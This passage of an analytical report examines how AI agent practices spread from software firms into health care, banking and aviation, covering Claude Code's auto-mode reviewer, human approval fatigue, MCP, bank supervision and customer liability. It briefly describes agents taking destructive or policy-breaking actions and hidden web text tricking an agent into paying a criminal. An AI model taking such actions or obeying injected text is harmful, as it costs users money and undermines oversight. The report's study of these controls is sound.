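| U.S. Census Bureau, May 2026 | Information | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| | Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 19.8% |
| | Retail | about 14% | 19.8% |
| Kent Applied, autumn 2026 | Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | 24.6% |
| Lichtenberg, December 2026 | Computing and publishing | above 60% | 25.0% |
| ONS, June 2026 | Information and communication | 58% | 35% |
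| | Construction | 13% | 35% |

The British figures for all businesses cover only those with ten or more employees, which partly explains why they are higher.

Technology firms lead in AI adoption, but finance is close behind and health care is slightly above the American average. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) likewise shows that workers in financial and professional services use generative AI more than those in health care, manufacturing or retail. Credit scoring took almost forty years to spread from loan offices to the mortgage market, but supervised sectors are adopting AI at nearly the same time as everyone else. A shared cause (better and cheaper models) therefore explains much of the spread, without supervised sectors inheriting practices from lightly regulated ones.

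However, a bank that uses AI to write advertisements counts as a user in these surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that sales and marketing was the most common use, at 52 percent of firms that used AI. It also found that workers in some firms used AI for their tasks even though the firm had not formally adopted it. Workers can therefore bring habits into a firm before its purchasing department has made any decision.

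Agents are much rarer in the official data. According to the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 16 percent of businesses used AI and 7 percent of those used agents, or about 1 percent of all businesses. The survey interviews date from 2025, so the current share is probably higher. An unofficial survey reported in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* put agent use at 8 percent in marketing and sales and 5 percent in risk, legal and compliance work.

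### Who approves an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the developer before every file change and command. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default conservative and introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Large companies had a few more weeks before the change. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. When a developer runs the agent unattended from a script, it still starts in manual mode and cannot take actions that need approval unless the developer has arranged for them in advance.

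The default changed in under five months, while the mortgage market has been trying to replace Classic FICO since 2014. One supplier controls this setting and can loosen it as easily as tighten it in an update, so early choices need not last long.

Auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project, install software the project already lists, and send code to the shared repository. By default it blocks the agent from putting software into live use, deleting cloud data in bulk, merging a change that no person has approved, or sending sensitive data outside. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person. These rules address the risks of software work, so an insurer that wants a person to approve every claim payment has to add that rule itself.

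Anthropic changed the default because users had apparently stopped reading the permission prompts. Users approved 97 percent of the prompts but rejected 39 percent of the longer plans Claude presented. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

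The decline over a session is the most useful result for other sectors, because a nurse or claims handler who answers dozens of prompts a day could tire in the same way. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. Developers may read more carefully when their own company's data is at risk. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

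OpenAI made different choices for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts without network access and runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers only the current project. It asks the user before going beyond these limits. The user can have an automated reviewer handle these requests, but that option is off by default. For its own staff, OpenAI turns the reviewer on and allows network access to a list of expected destinations. Two suppliers sell agents for the same work with different defaults, which is good evidence that the technology does not require either set of defaults.

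### Access, records, new models and losses

An agent on a developer's computer usually has that developer's access rights. Anthropic's default rules let Claude Code read the keys stored in a project's settings file and use each one with the service it belongs to. The rules block the agent from using the computer's own identity to log in elsewhere and from granting new permissions. This is reasonable for a developer, who could do the same things by hand, but a service that receives the developer's key may be unable to distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's. Hospitals keep access logs to find out who opened a patient's record, and a shared identity makes those logs less useful.

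Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, and auto mode blocks the agent from altering it. In 2025 the program deleted these files by default after 30 days without use, though users could choose a longer period. Thirty days is usually long enough to trace a bug, but a patient may dispute a decision years later.

Suppliers regularly replace the models behind their agents. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly available model. The model that reviews actions in auto mode can also change. It is currently Claude Sonnet 5 unless the customer's settings or cloud provider require another, and Anthropic is moving the reviews onto its own servers. If a hospital tested an agent in January, a different model could be checking the agent's actions by June. The Wisconsin researchers raised a similar concern when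 they warned that a supplier could update a scribe without notice.

Standard terms for business software usually leave most losses with the customer. The supplier promises no particular result and often caps its liability at about a year's fees. A customer that pays $20,000 a year and loses $500,000 through an agent's mistake can then recover at most $20,000 from the supplier. Anthropic also advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

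### The Model Context Protocol

Agents need connections to other software, and developers used to build these one at a time. Connecting five models to ten programs could take 50 connectors. With a common format, each model and each program needs only one, so 15 are enough. Anthropic published such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 for anyone to use free.

A program that supports MCP gives the agent a list of tools, each with a plain-language description and the inputs it requires. A calendar might offer one tool that finds a free hour and another that creates a meeting. The model picks a tool, the agent's software sends the request in the standard format, and the calendar returns the result. The model chooses based on the descriptions, so a misleading one can lead it to the wrong tool.

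OpenAI and Google announced support for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) in early 2025. That December, Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. MCP has since reached public institutions. The website that carries the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) offers an MCP connector to the bank's economic database, alongside an older one for Excel. Because that database is public, the bank did not have to decide which data each agent could see.

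A hospital does have to decide this, and the protocol left much of the problem to whoever builds the connection. The first version had no standard way for a program to check who was calling it. A revision in March 2025 added an optional one, based on a common method for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. For connectors that run on the user's own computer, the specification told developers to read login details from the environment they run in, which in practice often means using the developer's own keys. It also recommended that a person be able to refuse an agent's request, but a message format cannot enforce this. Anthropic lets the maker of a connector mark a tool as needing a person's answer, and Claude Code then asks even in auto mode, but this safeguard is missing if the maker omits the mark.

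Each new connector makes MCP more useful to the next firm, an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. An open format can also weaken lock-in to a model supplier, because a company can switch suppliers and keep its connectors, though it becomes more dependent on the protocol.

### Twenty steps at 99 percent

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and an error in one step makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them succeed is

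0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818,

or about 82 percent. For the whole task to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

| Success rate per step | All of 20 steps succeed | All of 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The harm a failure does depends on whether anyone can catch or undo it. If an agent carries out the 20-step task 1,000 times, about 182 runs will contain an error. Suppose each run produces a code change and tests reject 90 percent of the faulty ones. About 164 then go back for repair, and the other 18 enter the shared code, where a developer who notices the fault can restore the earlier version.

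Now suppose each run ends in a $1,000 payment that the sender cannot recall, and that any error sends the money to the wrong account. The company loses $182,000, and finding the errors with a test the next day recovers none of it. A check before payment that caught errors as well as the tests do would cut the loss to about $18,000. But the company would have to build that check and make the agent wait for it, whereas a software team usually has tests already.

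Some software work is irreversible too. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of the company's agents from ending training jobs on hundreds of specialised processors. Restoring the code that started such a job would not recover the lost hours of training.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands its task at the start may get every later step wrong. If this happens in one task out of 100 and the agent makes no other mistakes, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and 99 percent of tasks succeed. If instead no task contains more than one error, the errors ruin as many tasks as possible and only 80 percent succeed. With 99 percent reliability per step, the share of tasks that succeed must therefore lie between 80 and 99 percent, so the 82 percent calculated for independent errors is close to the worst case. Agents can also notice and correct a mistake,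 as in the refund example, so one bad step is less likely to ruin the task.

Clustered errors are less frequent but can do more damage at once. If each of the 20 steps is a payment, an agent that has misread the account list sends all 20 to the wrong accounts.

Independence also matters for safeguards, because a second check adds little if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' alertness had been unrelated to what auto mode missed, they would have caught about 16 of these (13.6 percent), but they caught only 6. Adding a human reviewer to the automated one would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. An organisation that counts a person's approval as an independent safeguard may therefore overestimate its protection.

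### More code and lighter review

Coding agents have also changed how much work managers expect and how closely people check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, following 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured in pull requests. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

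AI may have caused only part of that increase. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use stayed the same that month. By this measure, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show whether better models or something else caused it. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

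The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers left written comments on about 39 percent of pull requests before the change and 21 percent afterwards.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects that take longer to appear. The company was unusually favourable for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, compared with an estimated 12 percent in older ones, which was not statistically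 significant. Organisations that run on decades-old software can probably expect less than a doubling of output.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the study gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among the contributors who show the most automation, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. However, their work was already getting less review than average in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of AI.

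Both studies show that expectations changed in software companies, but neither followed a regulated organisation, so they don't show that anyone else has adopted those expectations. They would most likely spread through staff. A hospital's programmers use the same tools as programmers at a software company and may have worked at one, and their managers can read the same productivity figures. Some companies outside the technology industry have already adopted the lighter approval setting. According to Anthropic, one of them, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

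### Versions for health care

American hospitals that let a supplier handle patient data need a special contract under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Anthropic sells a version of its Claude Enterprise plan for this purpose, and Claude Code has a HIPAA configuration of its own. They differ from the standard versions as follows:

| Default | Standard version | HIPAA version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise: health-data contract | None | Applies once the account's owner switches on HIPAA compliance and accepts the contract |
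| Claude Enterprise: features | Normal range | Some covered by the contract, some available but not covered, some disabled |
| Claude Code on the user's computer: health-data contract | None | Applies only after the owner adds the separate configuration |
| Claude Code: approval of actions | Automated review | A person approves most actions |

The HIPAA configuration leaves some settings unchanged, so users can still switch to auto mode or to a mode that skips nearly all checks. To rule out auto mode, an administrator has to disable it centrally. OpenAI also lets a company restrict what all its Codex users may do, so a hospital could set up a stricter version of that agent too.

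A hospital that keeps the defaults gets the version designed for ordinary companies. Anthropic explains that standard Enterprise plans include no health-data contract until the owner acts, and that switching on HIPAA compliance for the plan does not extend the contract to Claude Code. Another risk is that employees can put patient data into features that are available but not covered, without seeing anything unusual. Administrators therefore need to know which features the contract covers.

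The return to manual approval is harder to judge. It keeps a person responsible for each action, which health regulators may value for its own sake. But Anthropic's own experiment suggests that people who face many prompts catch far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer does. The experiment did not test whether either would notice an improper disclosure of patient data, so a hospital cannot assume the result applies to it.

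The transfer is clear by the standards used for earlier cases, because health organisations buy the same program with some settings changed. Those changes also show that a supplier can replace a default when a regulated customer needs something else. The practice most likely to be left over from software work is the agent's use of a person's own access rights. This suited a developer working alone on project files, but it is harder to justify where the law expects an organisation to know who looked at each record. Giving every agent a separate identity is feasible, because companies already give automated programs their own accounts, but someone has to create those accounts and decide what each may open.

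## AI agents in banks: suppliers, contracts and supervision

Large banks already employ people to check a model before anyone relies on it, so they are more likely than most organisations to change a supplier's default settings. Banks have also been quick to adopt AI, which weakens the assumption that regulated sectors adopt it late and accept what other customers have already settled on.

### What banks run

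Banks use AI in small trials, in assistants for staff and customers, and in principle in agents that move money or change accounts on their own. Nearly everything that large American banks describe in public is an assistant. Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*, collected these examples from the banks' own executives:

| Bank | System | What it does | Reported use |
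|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Erica | Answers customers | More than 3.5 billion interactions |
| | Erica for Employees | Answers staff | 90% of staff |
| | EricaAssist | Guides service staff during calls | More than 18,000 staff |
| Citigroup | Citi Stylus | Summarises, translates and compares documents | 87% of staff |
| | Citi Sky | Advises wealthy customers, using Google technology | Launched in April 2026 |
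| Morgan Stanley | AI@MS | Assists staff, using OpenAI technology | Since September 2023 |

Some of these figures are weak evidence about recent AI. Erica dates from 2018, so its total includes years of use before generative chatbots existed. Bank of America calls EricaAssist an agent, but the employee on the phone decides what to do with its suggestions. It shortens calls by nearly a minute on average. If each of the 18,000 staff took 40 calls a day, that would free nearly 12,000 working hours daily, so a bank can profit a good deal from AI without letting it act on customers' accounts.

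Bank of America's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, told Kell that he eventually wants agents that act autonomously but has so far been cautious about them. He said recent incidents with agents elsewhere have proved him right. Morgan Stanley says it is "evolving toward" several agents working together, so this is still a plan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, found that early uses of generative AI and agents centred on productivity and customer service, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*. In spring 2026 the OCC wrote that banks "may consider expanding" such uses to material financial decisions, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In Britain, a survey of financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024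 found that 75 percent used some form of AI, but only 2 percent of the uses made decisions fully autonomously. The survey predates most of today's agents.

Still, the evidence that finance adopts AI early is good. JPMorgan Chase came first in *Fortune*'s 2026 ranking of 75 companies by AI use, and a dozen financial firms made the list, more than from any sector except technology. Kell also cites the consultancy BCG's estimate that financial institutions would spend 2 percent of their revenue on AI this year, about the same share as technology companies. Census figures put finance close behind the information sector. Morgan Stanley made its agreement with OpenAI in 2022, before ChatGPT's public release.

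Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' claims sceptically because nobody has a clear definition of an agent or a way to measure the returns. Spending and rankings are also inconclusive, since both can rise while people still make every important decision. The two sets of evidence are consistent if banks adopted assistants early but are still cautious about agents that act. There was then hardly an earlier, lightly regulated stage of assistant use from which banks could have inherited practices, although software companies clearly went first with agents that act on accounts.

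### How a bank admits a model

American banks developed their procedures for approving models under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The agencies replaced it in April 2026, but the procedures look much the same in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Staff enter it in an inventory of all the bank's models and record its purpose. They then judge its materiality, which depends on how much business it affects and how important that purpose is. A model that sets lending terms for a large portfolio gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for branch stationery.

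Reviewers then validate the model, normally before its first use. They have to be independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. They examine the model's assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3 percent of 10,000 past borrowers would default, the reviewers would look for about 300 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance would typically move that number by about √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17. A count of 420 would be off by 120, about seven times that amount, so the bank would need to adjust the model or have a good explanation, such as a recession. After approval, the bank repeats such comparisons as customers and markets change.

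Even if a supplier refuses to show its code or training data, the bank should learn how the model was designed and how it has performed, and test it against the bank's own results. If the bank urgently needs to use the model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use until then.

This procedure works poorly for agents. Suppose an agent settles disputed card payments and makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000. A reviewer who checks 300 finished cases has a 74 percent chance of finding no serious mistakes (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The reviewer would have to check about 3,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and somebody has to read each case to know whether the agent was right. If the supplier then replaces the underlying model, the bank has evidence about a product it no longer uses.

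### Guidance that leaves agents out

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the new guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It does not cover generative AI or agents. A footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind it.

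| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Non-binding, but widely treated as a set of requirements | Non-binding; ignoring it brings no supervisory criticism in itself |
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes in practice | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies can still act against a bank if poor control of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the industry had complained that the old guidance was applied too rigidly, especially at small banks. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

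One argument for leaving agents out of the guidance is that rules written for models that change once a year could force banks to spend months on paperwork for a version the supplier has already retired. But leaving them out also means that banks get the least specific advice on the newest and least tested systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, objects that bankers have to work out the answers themselves. In April the three agencies said they planned to ask the industry for information about its use of generative AI and agents, but that request would impose no rules.

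State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, most of them small. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to act on AI agents (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

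On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what officials used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that controls should depend on what could go wrong and how much a person is involved, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach covers the rule-based software that SR 26-2 leaves out.

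According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down before deployment what an agent may do, who may start it, which data it can open and when a person has to step in. The bank may also consider whether the agent's actions can be reversed, and treat wide permissions as a security weakness. A bank that did all this would be choosing its own settings instead of inheriting defaults chosen for programmers. But written limits achieve little unless they can stop a transaction, as Knight Capital's disconnected $2 million limit showed.

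The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC often uses "may" and "could" in its wording. But a bank that knows what an examiner will ask will probably prepare an answer. Banks built whole departments around SR 11-7, which was also formally optional.

### Cloud contracts as a precedent

Banks faced a similar problem with cloud computing, which start-ups and online shops had adopted first. Cloud companies sold everyone the same service on standard terms that did not let customers inspect the data centres. But bank supervisors expect to be able to examine a bank's work wherever the bank has it done.

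In the early 2010s the Dutch central bank insisted on a right to examine the cloud services that its banks used, and Microsoft and Amazon accepted contract terms granting it. In its 2019 outsourcing guidelines, the European Banking Authority asked for access, audit and exit terms across the European Union. The large suppliers now offer financial customers standard addenda with such terms. Banks can also audit a supplier jointly or rely partly on certificates from outside auditors, which spares the supplier from hosting hundreds of inspections.

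So the retrofit consisted mainly of changes to contracts, while banks still ran on the same data centres and software as everybody else. This approach has limits. Exit rights can oblige the supplier to keep the service going while a bank leaves, but somebody still has to rewrite every program that depends on the supplier's own tools.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, turned much of this into law. Every contract for technology services must state where data is processed, how the customer gets it back and when the customer may terminate. If the service supports an important function, the contract must also include:

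- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the financial firm and its supervisor
- service levels with precise performance targets, and a duty to report problems that could affect them
- tested plans for emergencies
- a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the customer moves elsewhere

DORA also lets European supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. A supplier that refuses information or an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. In November 2025 the supervisors designated the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. The list contained no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but a bank that uses their models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud relies on a designated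 company for part of the service.

Britain has a comparable scheme for critical suppliers. The financial regulators' rules for it took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers the Treasury designates. The Treasury had designated none by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed it to start with the major AI and cloud companies.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
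|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and exit terms | Compulsory under DORA | Supervisors expect them in important contracts | Non-binding guidance |
| Direct oversight of suppliers | 19 designated in November 2025 | Possible after Treasury designation | Agencies can examine companies that perform services for banks |

American supervisors are revising their 2023 guidance on suppliers. On 11 September 2026 they proposed less process and more attention to material risks. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities on their behalf (Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026)). The agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still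 stands.

### A model of lock-in and proxy compliance

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models mathematically how audit rights and exit rights interact. In the model, a supplier selling an AI system to an organisation such as a bank chooses how open the system is to inspection (t) and how much to spend on making it safer (e). The bank buys only if t reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor the system (m). If something goes wrong, a regulator can penalise the supplier only when there is usable evidence.

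In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 − e. The chance of usable evidence is

p = 1 − exp(−t − m),

so it rises with openness and with monitoring. The bank can recover part of its loss when evidence exists, but switching costs (s) shrink the recoverable share to 1/(1 + s). With s = 9, that is a tenth. A bank that cannot credibly threaten to leave gets little from proving that the product is faulty, so it monitors less.

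The supplier never offers more openness than the minimum. It has already made the sale, and any further openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely. With the minimum set at 0.2, its best choice of safety spending is

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ,

where Δ is the additional exposure created by independent audits. The division by 1 + m is there because a safer product attracts less monitoring, which gives the supplier a further reason to improve it. Safety spending cannot usefully exceed 0.6, at which point no harm remains.

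| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring (m) | Safety (e) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching costs | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| No switching costs | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 21% |
| Low switching costs and audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Burnat and Davidson report three of these cases. The row without switching costs comes from solving their equations with s = 0. In every row the supplier meets the visible requirement exactly, and the paperwork looks the same. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance" when safety falls below the best level for society, which is 0.6 here.

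Lock-in raises the chance of harm in this example, but removing it entirely would still leave a 21 percent chance. The main weakness is that the supplier controls most of the evidence. An independent audit exposure of about 0.42 would eliminate harm at any level of switching costs, so the value of 1 in the table is more than necessary. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for audits, because the model leaves out their cost. Burnat and Davidson also concede that an audit can be a ritual, in which case it adds little to Δ.

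The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted the model to real contracts. It includes only one supplier and one round of decisions. Competing suppliers might offer more openness to win a bank's business, and a supplier that hopes to renew a contract has a reason to protect its reputation. The model also takes switching costs as given, although suppliers can raise them through proprietary tools or lower them by supporting an open format such as the Model Context Protocol.

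For banks, the model's most useful prediction is that easier switching helps most where the buyer has a lot to lose and knows how to monitor. A large bank with a validation department fits that description better than a small clinic. In the model, asking a supplier for more documents raises t, while letting an official or an outside auditor examine the system raises Δ, although supplier rules often combine the two. DORA includes both, while most of what American guidance asks of banks falls under t and m.

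### Who sets the terms

The history of cloud contracts suggests that bank rules change what suppliers sell. Banks must demand audits, so a supplier that wants them as customers has to accept audits. The HIPAA version of Claude is a similar example from health care. Once a supplier has written such terms for one regulated customer, it can offer them to the next at little extra cost.

Small banks rent their account-keeping software from a few "core providers". In September 2026 regulators proposed closer supervision of these companies (Campbell (2026), *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). The regulators said that core providers sometimes give banks little information and can disrupt due diligence. *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how supplier risk becomes dependency when a bank lacks bargaining power. The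 OCC (2025) had already asked community banks about fees, contract negotiations, access to their own data and how hard it is to change provider. Core providers have sold to banks for decades, so a long history of supervision did not by itself give small customers good terms.

AI suppliers could end up in the same position. In the 2024 British survey, a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, and the three most common model providers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers that firms named. Suppliers also take part in discussions about the rules. When the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) developed recommendations on supplier risk, companies that sell generative AI and cloud services took part alongside banks and current and former officials. Their technical knowledge is useful in such discussions, but it also helps to read their recommendations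 sceptically.

Both views are right, but for banks of different sizes. JPMorgan can negotiate, and Morgan Stanley worked with OpenAI before the company was widely known. A small bank takes the contract it is offered. Compulsory terms such as DORA's help small banks most, because suppliers have to grant them the same audit and exit rights as large banks. When guidance is optional, small banks have to ask for those rights themselves.

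### Customers who bring their own agents

A bank controls the agents it buys, but its customers can also use their own. An agent running in a customer's browser can log in with the customer's password, and the bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

Beliūnas (2026) reports in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were blocking AI agents in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* that banks had detected agents opening account pages and attempting transactions against bank policy. According to Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, a post on a consultant's blog, Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what an agent does with their accounts.

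On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' policies on AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was investigating whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers. No official has announced a finding.

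The dispute is about Regulation E, a federal rule decades older than today's AI agents. If a thief steals a customer's password and takes $2,000, the customer loses at most $50 if they report it within two business days of finding out. Reporting later can raise that to $500, or more if the customer ignores a statement for over 60 days. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. If this exception covers AI agents, a customer whose agent sends $2,000 to the wrong account bears the whole loss. Under the usual liability cap of a year's fees, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from the agent's supplier.

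Banks can reasonably argue that they should not have to cover the mistakes of a customer's agent, because they did not choose it, cannot test it and may not know it is there. If they had to cover those mistakes, they would be insuring every product a customer chose to try.

However, the rule was written with people in mind, and it is unclear whether an AI agent, or the company running it, counts as a person to whom the customer gave the password. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into paying a criminal, the customer did hand over the password, but the loss looks much more like theft than a careless instruction. Federal law forbids contracts that waive customers' protections under the statute, so a bank cannot settle the question by rewriting its terms. Lawyers expect the question to reach the courts (Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

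A bank could remove part of the problem by issuing an agent its own credentials, which might let it read balances and pay saved recipients up to $200 a day. The bank would then know which requests came from the agent and could cancel its access without locking out the customer. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to gain access. Budgeting apps similarly asked people for their bank passwords for years, until banks and data companies began to replace the passwords with limited permissions.

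### Testing the claim for agents

Software companies gave agents long tasks before banks gave them access to accounts, so agents that act were used in a lightly regulated sector first. Assistants did not follow this order, since large banks adopted them about as early as anyone.

There is plenty of evidence that practices transfer to banking as well as to health care, because banks build on models that OpenAI and Google sell to every industry. There is less evidence that particular settings transfer. No published source shows a bank running an agent on customer accounts under the approval rules or record-keeping periods that a supplier chose for programmers. Many such settings also change too fast to be inherited. Anthropic, for example, changed its approval default within five months.

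As in hospitals, an agent's use of a person's own login looks most like a leftover from lightly regulated deployments, because a bank has to know who ordered a payment and giving agents separate credentials is feasible. In banking, though, the practice came in through customers, and neither model validation nor supplier checks cover them.

Even the habit of sharing bank passwords may come more from consumer finance than from software work, since people were giving them to budgeting apps well before agents existed. The habit would still have carried over from a lightly regulated setting, but a different one. Better and cheaper models explain most of the rest, including why banks and software companies adopted assistants at nearly the same time.

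## Aircraft software: a sector that set its own requirements

An aviation authority has to approve an airliner's design, including its software, before the aircraft carries passengers, so the manufacturer cannot install flight-control software first and add safeguards once customers complain. The industry's main software standard is also its own. Manufacturers and officials wrote the first version in the early 1980s, when few people had a computer at home. Aviation is therefore a case where practices largely did not carry over from lightly regulated products, although tablets, a consumer product, eventually reached the cockpit.

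### Grading software by the harm it could cause

The current standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011. RTCA, an American non-profit, developed it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. A manufacturer may propose another method but must convince the authority that it is as good.

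Engineers first work out what could happen if a function failed or misbehaved. The worst plausible effect determines the software's level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the manufacturer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change a result by itself |
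| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The objectives cover the whole development process. Engineers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and derive tests from the requirements. They then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must confirm that the team has met the objective.

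This process should find code like Knight Capital's Power Peg function, which had been unused for nine years but could still run. The manufacturer would have to remove such code or show that nothing could switch it on by accident.

### Four tests for one decision

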